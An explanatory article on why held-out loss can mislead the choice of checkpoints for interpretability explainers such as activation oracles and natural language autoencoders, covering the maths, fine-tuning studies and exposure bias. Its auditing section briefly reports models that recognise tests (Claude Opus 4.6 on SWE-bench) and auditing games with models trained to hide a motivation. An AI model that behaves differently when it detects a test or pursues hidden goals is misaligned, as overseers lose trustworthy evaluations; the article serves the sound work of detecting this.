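# Why likelihood scores can mislead checkpoint selection for interpretability tools

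## Explainer models, checkpoints and the loss used to choose between them

An explainer model is a language model that describes in words what another language model, the target model, represents internally. Researchers use explainers mainly for auditing, which means finding out things about a model that its ordinary output does not show, such as a hidden goal or an unspoken inference that the current task is a test.

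Training changes an explainer's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in many small steps, and engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. A single run can produce dozens of checkpoints, but an auditor will normally use only one. The choice matters because different auditing skills peak at different points in the same run, as Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*.

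Held-out loss takes the least compute of any score for ranking checkpoints. It measures how much probability a checkpoint gives to reference answers that engineers kept out of the training data. Auditors have no reference answers and instead read text that the explainer generates by itself. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may not generate the most accurate text.

### How a checkpoint gets its score

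A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To do this, it passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector at each token position, often containing thousands of numbers. These vectors are called activations. They encode information the model has computed about the text so far, but people can't read them directly. Explainers are meant to put some of that information into words.

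Suppose an explainer receives an input *x* (activations, perhaps with a question) and a reference answer *y* exists for it. Teacher forcing means predicting each token of *y* with the true preceding tokens supplied, whatever the explainer itself would have generated there. The held-out loss averages the negative log-probability of the correct token over all *N* tokens in the held-out answers:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

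A lower loss is better, and a loss of zero would mean that the checkpoint gave every correct token a probability of 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, exp(*L*). A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Because the exponential preserves order, loss and perplexity always rank checkpoints the same way.

In free generation, the explainer has no reference text and predicts each token from the input and the tokens it has already produced. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

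In a training example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the question is "What is the assistant's tone?" and the reference answer is "Formal and professional". Suppose each word is one token and, using invented numbers, a checkpoint gives "Formal" a probability of 0.30 as the first word, "and" 0.90 after "Formal", and "professional" 0.80 after "Formal and". The probability of the full answer is the product of the three, 0.216. The loss per token is −ln(0.216)/3, about 0.51, which corresponds to a respectable perplexity of about 1.67.

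If the same checkpoint gives "Casual" a probability of 0.35 as the opening word when it generates an answer, greedy decoding begins with "Casual", and the finished answer may well be "Casual and friendly", which is fluent but wrong. Two of the three terms in the loss came from positions after the word "Formal", which this checkpoint would never have produced under greedy decoding.

People use the loss anyway because it is quick to compute and requires no grading. Given the true tokens, a model can process every position of an answer in a single pass, and the training code already contains the calculation. Free generation needs one pass per token, and then a person or an LLM judge (a language model used for grading) has to mark the result.

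Likelihood guides design choices in this field. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained their explainer to maximise the log-probability of reference answers and generated its answers greedily. They chose which layer of the target to take activations from, and which layer of the explainer to put them into, by the lowest loss on test data. Karvonen and colleagues were more careful when choosing the learning rate for the version of their explainer built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They used measures close to the training data, including validation loss, together with separate evaluations on unfamiliar tasks.

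### Activation oracles

LatentQA, a term from Pan and colleagues, is the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in natural language. An activation oracle (AO) is an explainer trained broadly on this task so that an auditor can ask it questions quite unlike those in its training data. Karvonen and colleagues built AOs for four target models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5), starting each AO as a copy of its target.

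To use one, an auditor first runs the target model on some text and records activations from a chosen layer. The auditor then writes a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens (one for each activation) and a question, for instance "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes the prompt, the program changes its internal state at the placeholders. If *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder after its second layer, and *v* is the activation from the target, the new value is

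$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The fraction keeps only the direction of *v*, and the factor in front gives it the same length as *h*. This puts activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in size, on the same scale. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector because replacing *h*, as Pan and colleagues had done, worked badly at this depth, where activations at the placeholder positions grew by a factor of 100,000 during training. The oracle then generates its answer token by token, as any chatbot does.

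AO training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a cross-entropy loss, which is the formula above applied to training answers. An AO's held-out loss therefore measures how well it does the training task on new examples. The training set has about a million examples of three kinds.

About 64,000 are questions about system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. Pan and colleagues made this dataset from synthetic conversations in which the assistant is given an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from part of the conversation and must answer a question about how the assistant behaves. A language model with access to the system prompt wrote the reference answers, so they are correct by construction, but each could be worded in many other ways.

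Another 336,000 are yes/no questions, 48,000 from each of seven existing classification datasets. They cover, for example, whether a statement is true, whether a film review is positive and what tense a verb is in.

The remaining 600,000 examples are context prediction, also known as PastLens or FutureLens, in which the oracle has to output the tokens that came just before or after the activations in the source text. The task needs no labels, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited. Karvonen and colleagues give the length of the passage to predict as 1 to 20 tokens in their main text and 1 to 50 in an appendix.

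These proportions affect what a held-out loss would measure. A yes/no answer is about one token long, and an answer about a system prompt is perhaps twenty. At those lengths, context prediction supplies around 80 per cent of all answer tokens if its passages run up to 20 tokens, and around 90 per cent if they run up to 50. If the held-out set had the same mixture and every token had equal weight, the loss would therefore mostly measure how well a checkpoint reproduces nearby text, and the questions that resemble an auditor's would hardly affect it. Anyone who reports a loss for such a model should at least split it by task.

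Training takes little compute by the standards of the field. The AO for Qwen3-8B took about 10 hours on a single H100, a data-centre processor, because Karvonen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. This makes it practical to train for longer, save many checkpoints and repeat the run with other settings, but evaluating each result carefully takes more effort than producing it.

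### Natural language autoencoders

AO training needs questions with known answers, but much of what an auditor would like to know about an activation has no known answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this problem by asking for a description good enough to rebuild the activation from. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation.

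The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target. Its fixed prompt includes an instruction to describe the vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces a special token in this prompt, and the verbalizer then samples an explanation at temperature 1. The prompt contains no question, so the explanation can cover anything the activation encodes. The reconstructor is a copy of the target cut off after the layer the activation came from. It receives the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts its internal state at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

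Training has two stages, and the first is a warm start. It is needed because a plain copy of the target outputs nonsense when given one of its own mid-layer activations in place of a word, having never received such an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut text snippets off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. They asked it for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

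For the verbalizer, this stage is supervised training on reference texts, with a held-out loss like an AO's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a likelihood score to set the constant that multiplies the activation. They tried several values and kept the one with the widest gap between the final loss on randomised summaries and on correct ones. They describe this gap as an imperfect proxy that takes little compute.

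Then comes reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. One step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of activations from the target model.
2. Sample several explanations of each activation from the verbalizer.
3. Pass every explanation through the reconstructor and measure the squared distance between its output and the true activation.
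4. Adjust the verbalizer so that explanations with a smaller distance than others for the same activation become more likely.
5. Adjust the reconstructor, by ordinary regression, to come closer to the true activations from these same texts.

That reward does not depend on whether the descriptions are in readable English, so in principle the two models could settle on a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the warm start and an added penalty to prevent this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler term, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The term compares the verbalizer's next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. Penalizing drift from the verbalizer's initial style discourages descriptions that only the reconstructor can use.

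Bazzani and Mossing give a compact version of the recipe for an open model, Qwen3-8B. They take activations from layer 24 and run a warm start on five positions from each of 100,000 web documents, followed by 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Each round uses 256 activations, with eight explanations of up to 150 tokens for each activation. One run therefore generates about a million explanations, none of which has a reference text.

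The standard score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Write *h* for an activation, *z* for an explanation sampled from the verbalizer, AR(*z*) for the reconstructor's output and *h̄* for the mean activation. Then

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where 𝔼 stands for an average over activations and, in the numerator, over sampled explanations as well. Guessing the mean every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the mean left an average squared error of 0.50 and the NLA left 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 for their finished NLAs.

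FVE measures how well one particular reconstructor can recover the activation from text the verbalizer generated freely. It is not a likelihood, since its formula contains no reference answer or token probability. An auditor will read the same kind of text, so in that respect FVE is closer to actual use than an AO's held-out loss. However, a human reader may interpret the text quite differently from the reconstructor.

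### What auditors do with the text

Anthropic has used NLAs to audit its models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, against less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Auditors want to know this even when the model's output never mentions it, because a test result is less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. An early version of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The explanations pointed to a fixation on the user's supposed native language, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

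Explainer models have also been tested in controlled settings. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden motivation, and an auditor, here an AI agent, tries to find it. Anthropic reports that an auditor with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without an NLA, its success rate stayed below 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. Karvonen and colleagues tested AOs on models that play a word game, giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it. When asked directly for the word, the oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. Both tools improved results, but most attempts still failed. An oracle that misses the word still produces an answer, and Karvonen and colleagues note that its training gives it no way to express doubt.

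Fluent false explanations are particularly harmful in an audit. Researchers call a specific claim that is false or unsupported a confabulation, and both kinds of explainer produce them. One NLA explanation of a rhyme about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the rhyme. An auditor can catch that error by reading the text, but can't check a claim that the model was planning to deceive someone in the same way. An explanation may also describe the explainer's own inference instead of the target model's. In a summary of the oracle work, Anthropic gives the example of a target that has registered several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself, and the auditor would wrongly attribute it to the target.

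Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much a reader can learn from such text. For nearly a hundred real conversations on each of two target models, a generator wrote a short true account and several fluent rivals with one or two claims altered. An LLM judge then had to rank the true account first. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled evidence and 100 per cent is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 92 to 100 per cent with the transcript. It scored 12 per cent for one target and about 25 for the other with the NLA's explanation, and 19 per cent with an AO's answer. The explanations were good enough to show which conversation they came from, but of little use for telling a true account from a similar false one. An auditor has to make much the same distinction when choosing between competing hypotheses about a model.

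The questions put to an oracle add another risk, because they give it a theme to build on. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their AOs about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently described how users choose a brand name to be "sticky" in their minds. The held-out loss would have been the same if the oracle had answered correctly, because it depends only on the probabilities of reference tokens, not on the answers the oracle generates.

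## Why a lower loss need not mean better answers

If a checkpoint's probabilities matched the reference answers perfectly, answers sampled from it would be as accurate as the references. No real checkpoint matches them perfectly, and the number of false answers that a small mismatch allows depends heavily on how long the answers are.

### What a small shortfall guarantees

For one input, let *P* be the distribution of reference answers, meaning how often whoever writes the references would give each possible answer. Let *Q* be the checkpoint's own distribution over answers. The expected loss on a whole answer splits into two parts:

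$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[-\log Q(y)\right] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q)$$

This follows from writing −log *Q*(*y*) as −log *P*(*y*) plus log(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)) and averaging each term over the reference answers. The first average is the entropy *H*(*P*), which measures how unpredictable the references are. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *Q* from *P*, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

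If the writers of the references chose at random among four equally good wordings, even a perfect checkpoint would have a loss of ln 4 per answer, about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This minimum loss is the entropy of the references. It is the same for every checkpoint, so the loss ranks checkpoints by their divergence, apart from chance variation in the held-out sample. But nobody knows the entropy of real reference answers, so a loss of 0.5 per token could be nearly all entropy or mostly divergence.

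The divergence limits how often a checkpoint can be wrong. The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of answers. Take the set of all false answers. If the references are never false, *P* gives this set a probability of zero, so an explainer that samples at temperature 1 answers falsely with a probability no greater than the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts a ceiling on that distance. For an answer of *T* tokens and an excess loss of ε per token above the entropy,

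$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q)} = \sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}$$

An excess of 0.01 nats per token looks negligible. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, treat all learning rates within 0.01 nats of the best one as belonging to the same plateau. Here is what that excess allows at different lengths:

| Kind of answer | Tokens | Ceiling on false answers |
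|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 7% |
| Short phrase | 5 | 16% |
| Reply about a system prompt | 20 | 32% |
| Long description | 100 | 71% |
| NLA explanation at a 150-token limit | 150 | 87% |

At 200 tokens the ceiling reaches 100 per cent and the inequality guarantees nothing.

Most checkpoints will make fewer errors than their ceiling allows, but an ordinary one can come close to it. Over 100 tokens, an excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat. If a checkpoint matches the references perfectly on 99 tokens, and the whole nat falls on the one word that makes the answer true or false, that word has a probability of e⁻¹, about 0.37. The checkpoint then gets it wrong in 63 per cent of samples. Over five tokens, the same excess per token adds up to only 0.05 nats, and even if all of that fell on the one word, its probability would be 0.95.

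The checkpoint with the lower loss therefore has the lower ceiling, but its actual error rate may still be the higher of the two.

### A decisive word among routine ones

Most words in an explanation are there for grammar or are easy to predict from the words before them. A 30-token answer might have 29 routine tokens and one word that states whether the target model interpreted a conversation as a test or as real use. If that word is wrong, the answer is false. The numbers below are invented.

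| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each routine token | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the correct decisive word | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Loss on the decisive word | 2.30 | 0.22 |
| Mean loss over all 30 tokens | 0.560 | 0.568 |

Checkpoint A has the lower loss, so selecting by loss would keep it. But when sampling this answer, A gets the decisive word wrong nine times in ten, compared with two in ten for B.

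A gives the routine tokens a typical probability of 0.61 instead of 0.56, a small advantage that could come just from learning the reference writer's habits of phrasing. Dividing the decisive word's probability by eight raises the total loss by ln 8, or 2.08 nats, but lowering the loss by 0.072 nats on each of the 29 routine tokens is enough to offset that. In a 150-token explanation, 0.014 nats per routine token would be enough.

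Computing the loss on the decisive word alone would reverse the ranking. But someone would first have to mark that word in every reference answer, and some answers have several decisive words or express the point through a whole clause. Yes/no questions avoid this problem because the answer is the decisive word, but their loss can still mislead when the model is overconfident.

### A good score for a source of noise

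A model can have an excellent loss and generate almost nothing but noise. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, set out the argument for models of images and credit it to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good model *p* and a source of pure noise *q*, and build a mixture that draws from the good model only 1 per cent of the time:

$$m(y) = 0.01\,p(y) + 0.99\,q(y)$$

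Since *m*(*y*) is never smaller than 0.01 *p*(*y*),

$$-\log m(y) \le -\log p(y) + \log 100$$

The mixture's loss on a whole image or answer is at most 4.61 nats higher than the good model's. Theis and colleagues point out that the gap between two models can be thousands of nats, even for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The mixture's penalty is small even for a 100-token text, at most 0.046 nats per token. For a five-token answer it can reach 0.92 nats per token, which is large enough to notice.

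The penalty is small because of teacher forcing. Suppose the noise consists of tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. Before any text appears, the odds are 99 to 1 that the mixture is producing noise, so its loss on the first reference token is about 4.6 nats higher than the good model's. If the good model gives that token a probability of 0.5, the token is 25,000 times as likely under the good model as under the noise. The odds become about 250 to 1 in favour of the good model, and from the second token on, the mixture predicts almost as well as the good model alone. In free generation, the mixture supplies its own first token, which is noise 99 per cent of the time, and the tokens that follow it are then noise too.

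No training run would produce this mixture, and the checkpoints of one run differ from each other far less than *p* differs from *q*. The argument shows only that the loss alone can't rule out such a model. Theis and colleagues also show that the mixture may remain useful for some purposes. Given an image or part of one, it can still classify or fill in missing pixels well, because the input makes clear that the good component applies. Similarly, if someone uses the mixture to compare the probabilities of two long text answers, the noise contributes almost nothing to either, so the good component determines which ranks higher. The mixture would therefore pass a multiple-choice test, even though the text it generates would be useless to a reader.

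The reverse case, good output with a poor loss, is more likely in practice. Theis and colleagues give the example of a lookup table that reproduces stored training images. Its samples look perfect, but it gives almost no probability to any new image. A less extreme version can occur with explainers, because a true answer can usually be worded in several ways. Suppose the reference answers use four wordings equally often. One checkpoint gives the first wording a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, so it never gives a false answer. Its expected loss is 3.46 nats per answer. Another gives each wording 0.20 and spreads the remaining 0.20 over false answers. Its expected loss is 1.61 nats. Selecting by loss would therefore favor the second checkpoint, even though a fifth of its answers are false.

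### Overconfidence

Loss depends on how sure a checkpoint is, as well as on whether it is right. Imagine an early checkpoint that answers 70 per cent of yes/no questions correctly and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6. Later in the run, the model answers 80 per cent correctly but gives its preferred answer 0.99 every time. The two losses are

$$-0.7\ln 0.6 - 0.3\ln 0.4 \approx 0.63$$

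$$-0.8\ln 0.99 - 0.2\ln 0.01 \approx 0.93$$

The later checkpoint makes a third fewer mistakes than the earlier one, but its loss is almost 50 per cent higher. It gets a fifth of the questions wrong, and nearly all of its loss comes from these questions, each of which has a loss of 4.6 nats.

This kind of overconfidence can develop when a model trains on the same examples many times. Once the model assigns the highest probability to the right training answers, it can reduce its training loss further only by raising that probability. On held-out questions, greater confidence lowers the loss very little where the model is right, because the loss there is already close to zero, but it can raise the loss without limit where the model is wrong.

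The distortion in the example can easily be removed by adjusting the temperature. Raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that they sum to 1 changes the temperature to τ without changing which answer ranks first. The best single τ is about 0.48 for the early checkpoint, which sharpens its probabilities to 0.7, and about 3.3 for the later one, which softens them to 0.8. The losses become 0.61 and 0.50, so the better checkpoint now has the lower loss. Anyone who selects by loss can make this adjustment with little effort, provided they fit τ on different questions from those used for the comparison. The adjustment won't help with decisive words or unfamiliar wordings, and on real data, where confidence varies from question to question, one temperature may correct only part of the error.

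Whether overconfidence matters to an auditor depends on how they use the explainer. With greedy decoding, the later checkpoint answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and the earlier one 70 per cent. With sampling at temperature 1, the gap widens to 79 per cent against 54, because the earlier checkpoint is less confident and often samples its less probable answer. An auditor who treats an answer's probability as a sign of its reliability is worse off with the later checkpoint, which gives its top answer a probability of 99 per cent even when that answer is wrong.

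### Fine-tuning studies up to 2024

A language model's answers can improve even as its validation loss gets worse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how this happened when OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In the first stage, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. By validation loss, the model was overfitting after the first epoch. Yet with further epochs, people preferred its answers more often, and it scored higher on a reward model, a separate model trained to predict such preferences. OpenAI used the reward-model score to choose the final model of this stage. That score was a rough guide, since reward models trained on some labellers predicted other labellers' preferences 69.6 per cent of the time.

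In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, got worse, while ChatGPT rated the model's generated answers increasingly helpful. Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters showed a similar trend. Zhou and colleagues chose checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts.

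Some of the disagreement between perplexity and grades may reflect a difference in material, because the held-out answers came only from Stack Exchange, while the prompts for the graded answers came from Reddit or from the researchers themselves.

Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct-SkillMix*, avoided this by measuring loss and quality on the same held-out prompts as well as on an outside benchmark. They fine-tuned a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on 4,000 synthetic examples and saved a checkpoint after each of 15 epochs. The quality measure is a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a GPT-4 judge prefers the checkpoint's answer to one from GPT-4-Turbo, with a correction for the judge's bias towards long answers. The outside benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 prompts. Some of the 15 epochs:

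| Epoch | Held-out loss | Win rate on 100 held-out prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 1.19 | 27.8% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0% | 28.2% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 44.1% | 30.1% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

The loss is lowest at epoch 2, when the model wins 16.5 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Kaur and colleagues chose epoch 11, which has the best win rate on the held-out prompts, and got 29.8 per cent. By then perplexity had risen from about 3.3 to 8.9. Overconfidence or a narrowing choice of wording would explain why the loss rose steeply while the answers improved, but the table doesn't show which it was.

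Choosing epoch 11 mattered much less than not stopping at epoch 2. Every checkpoint from epoch 7 onwards scored between 28.1 and 30.8 per cent on AlpacaEval, and the last scored highest. With only 100 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about five points, so the 52.8 per cent at epoch 11 was probably partly due to luck. Judging 100 answers from each of 15 checkpoints was still practical, as it took slightly less than twice as many calls to the judge as one full AlpacaEval run.

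All three studies involve many passes over a small dataset, and all grade open-ended answers by preference or helpfulness, which reward tone and layout as well as accuracy. A checkpoint that has learned a pleasing style could therefore score well without being any more accurate. Accuracy is the most important quality in an explainer, so these results are weaker evidence about explainers than they first appear.

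Likelihood can also lose its connection with quality when the inputs change. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested a model that had learned to summarise BBC news articles. They gave it 100 texts from each of four sources, had three people rate every summary from 1 to 5, and compared the median rating with the perplexity of the summary. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated, came out as follows (positive values mean that lower perplexity went with higher ratings):

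| Source of the texts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BBC articles, as in training | 0.256 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.186 |
| Informal stories from Reddit | 0.081 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.068 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.256 means that perplexity puts 63 per cent of pairs in the right order, and 0.068 means 53 per cent, little better than chance. With 100 texts per source, neither of the two lowest correlations is distinguishable from zero. One common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence unrelated to the news.

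Ren and colleagues used the perplexity of the model's own output to compare texts under one fixed model. Held-out loss is a different quantity, used here to compare checkpoints on reference answers. By analogy, though, their result suggests that a likelihood score that works on familiar material may carry little information about an activation oracle's answers to unfamiliar questions.

### Tests from 2026

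The studies above each followed only a few runs. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how selecting checkpoints by loss affects accuracy across many runs. Their main collection has 1,038 checkpoints from 75 fine-tuning runs, using models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the runs were on mathematics and the rest on commonsense questions. In the median run, the best and worst checkpoints differed in accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. On average, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.76 points less accurate than the last checkpoint of the same run (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32).

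They then compared loss with two selection rules based on generated answers. The first keeps the checkpoint with the most correct answers on the validation questions. The second works without using the correct answers. It finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints of a run, then keeps the checkpoint that agrees with these most often. The table gives the selected checkpoint's accuracy on separate test questions minus the last checkpoint's, in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

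| Selection rule | Mathematics, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 new runs | GSM8K with more validation questions, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | −0.10 (−0.97 to +1.36) |
| Most correct answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) | +0.35 (−0.36 to +1.34) |
| Most agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) | +0.03 (−0.28 to +0.39) |

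In the first two groups of runs, selecting a checkpoint by loss gave worse results than keeping the last one. Both generation-based rules beat selection by loss, by 0.71 and 0.85 points in mathematics and by slightly more than a point on commonsense questions, but neither did measurably better than keeping the last checkpoint. In the third group, the intervals are too wide to show which rule is better. The commonsense result deserves particular weight because Chang and colleagues fixed the protocol before they trained those models.

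In mathematics, more validation data did not clearly improve checkpoint selection by loss. Going from 32 questions to about 310 improved results by 0.32 points when checkpoints were selected by correct answers, but by only 0.05 when they were selected by loss, with an interval that includes zero. If the problem were chance variation in a small sample, the extra questions should have helped. This suggests a systematic difference between the loss and the accuracy of generated answers, though Chang and colleagues did not look for its cause.

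Selecting checkpoints by their generated answers can also mislead. When Chang and colleagues picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half of the test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other, so almost all of the apparent gain came from choosing and scoring on the same questions. The same effect probably contributed to the 52.8 per cent at epoch 11 in the Instruct-SkillMix run.

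The losses in this study are far smaller than the 13 points at stake in that run. The tasks also differ, since each question here has one short correct answer that a program can check. Keeping the last checkpoint is also a safer default when briefly fine-tuning on a single skill than when training an explainer, since Bazzani and Mossing found that an explainer's different auditing skills peak at different times.

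Other results from the same year support selecting by loss. O'Neill and colleagues at the company Baseten fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets from customers, varying the learning rate and batch size. For 220 of the resulting models, they compared the loss on 200 test examples per dataset with GPT-5.5's grades for generated answers. Among models with the same base model, dataset and type of fine-tuning, a lower loss went with higher grades. Rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would be perfect agreement. They conclude that selecting by loss is sound within one recipe.

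O'Neill and colleagues' data suit the loss unusually well. A language model drafted each training answer and revised it until it passed the task's evaluation. The same evaluation graded the fine-tuned models, so coming closer to the references was nearly the same as scoring well. The references also contained no contradictory answers, and each model went through its 5,000 examples only once, which left little opportunity for overconfidence from repetition. O'Neill and colleagues compared finished runs with different settings, not checkpoints from one run. They also left out four other models because their output never ended, a fault that matters a great deal to a reader.

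They also studied longer training and got a different result from InstructGPT's. After about two epochs, validation loss rose, the graded quality of the answers did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions, so stopping near the lowest loss would have been right in that case.

Lower loss is a less reliable sign of better answers when the comparison crosses model families. O'Neill and colleagues tested nine base models before any fine-tuning. Within each family, models with lower loss got better grades on every dataset. But on some of the datasets, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size and still got lower grades. When the families were pooled, the correlation between loss and grades weakened to −0.35. A team choosing between explainers built from different base models should expect the same problem.

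Results from pretraining are similar. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight ways of training on a limited supply of text, with each model at or near its lowest validation loss. Every method that altered the text to get more use out of it beat the plain baseline's average of 41.0 per cent on five benchmarks, as expected from the losses. Among the better methods, the rankings by loss and accuracy did not fully match, and individual benchmark scores were too noisy for fine distinctions. Loss separated clearly better models from clearly worse ones but was less reliable for comparing models of similar quality, which neighbouring checkpoints of a single run usually are.

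Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026), in *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, show how the loss can be a good guide and a bad one in the same experiment. They trained three very small models to write Python code, each for 40 epochs from three random starting points. One was an ordinary model with two layers, one an ordinary model with 20 layers, and one a recursive model that passes its input through the same two layers again and again. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the generated code from 0 to 10. Read at its own lowest loss, each model has the same rank on both measures:

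| Model | Lowest validation loss | Grade for generated code |
|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | 1.15 | 3.12 |
| Recursive | 1.28 | 2.85 |
| 2 layers | 1.38 | 2.49 |

The 20-layer model reached its lowest loss at epoch 20 and then overfitted. By epoch 40 its loss had risen to 1.45, the worst of the three models, but the grade for its code had fallen only from 3.12 to 3.01, still the best. Ranking the models by loss at epoch 40 would have put the model with the best code last. Selecting by loss within the 20-layer run would have done no harm, because the checkpoint with the lowest loss was also slightly better at writing code. However, the size of the rise in loss after epoch 20 was a poor guide to how much the code got worse.

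## What happens when a model builds on its own mistakes

Under teacher forcing, the words before each position in an answer (the prefix) are always correct, but in free generation an explainer continues from its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and the held-out loss can't measure it. The damage depends on how long the text is and how well the model recovers from errors. Researchers disagree about how well models recover.

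### The cost of a single mistake

The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert's recorded choices. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each choice as a separate prediction problem. Its weakness is that expert drivers rarely stray to the edge of the road, so the program sees few examples of steering back. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning applied to text. The prefix is the situation, the next token is the choice, and the writer of the reference text is the expert.

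Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write it as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here π is the learner, π* is the expert, *T* is the number of steps, and *J* is the expected total cost of a run in which each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner's choice differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. For an explainer, *T* is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the explainer's error rate under teacher forcing.

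One factor of *T* comes from the learner having *T* chances to go wrong, and the other from the fact that an early mistake can spoil nearly all the steps that follow. After the first mistake, the learner may be in situations that no expert recorded, and ε doesn't measure how it behaves there.

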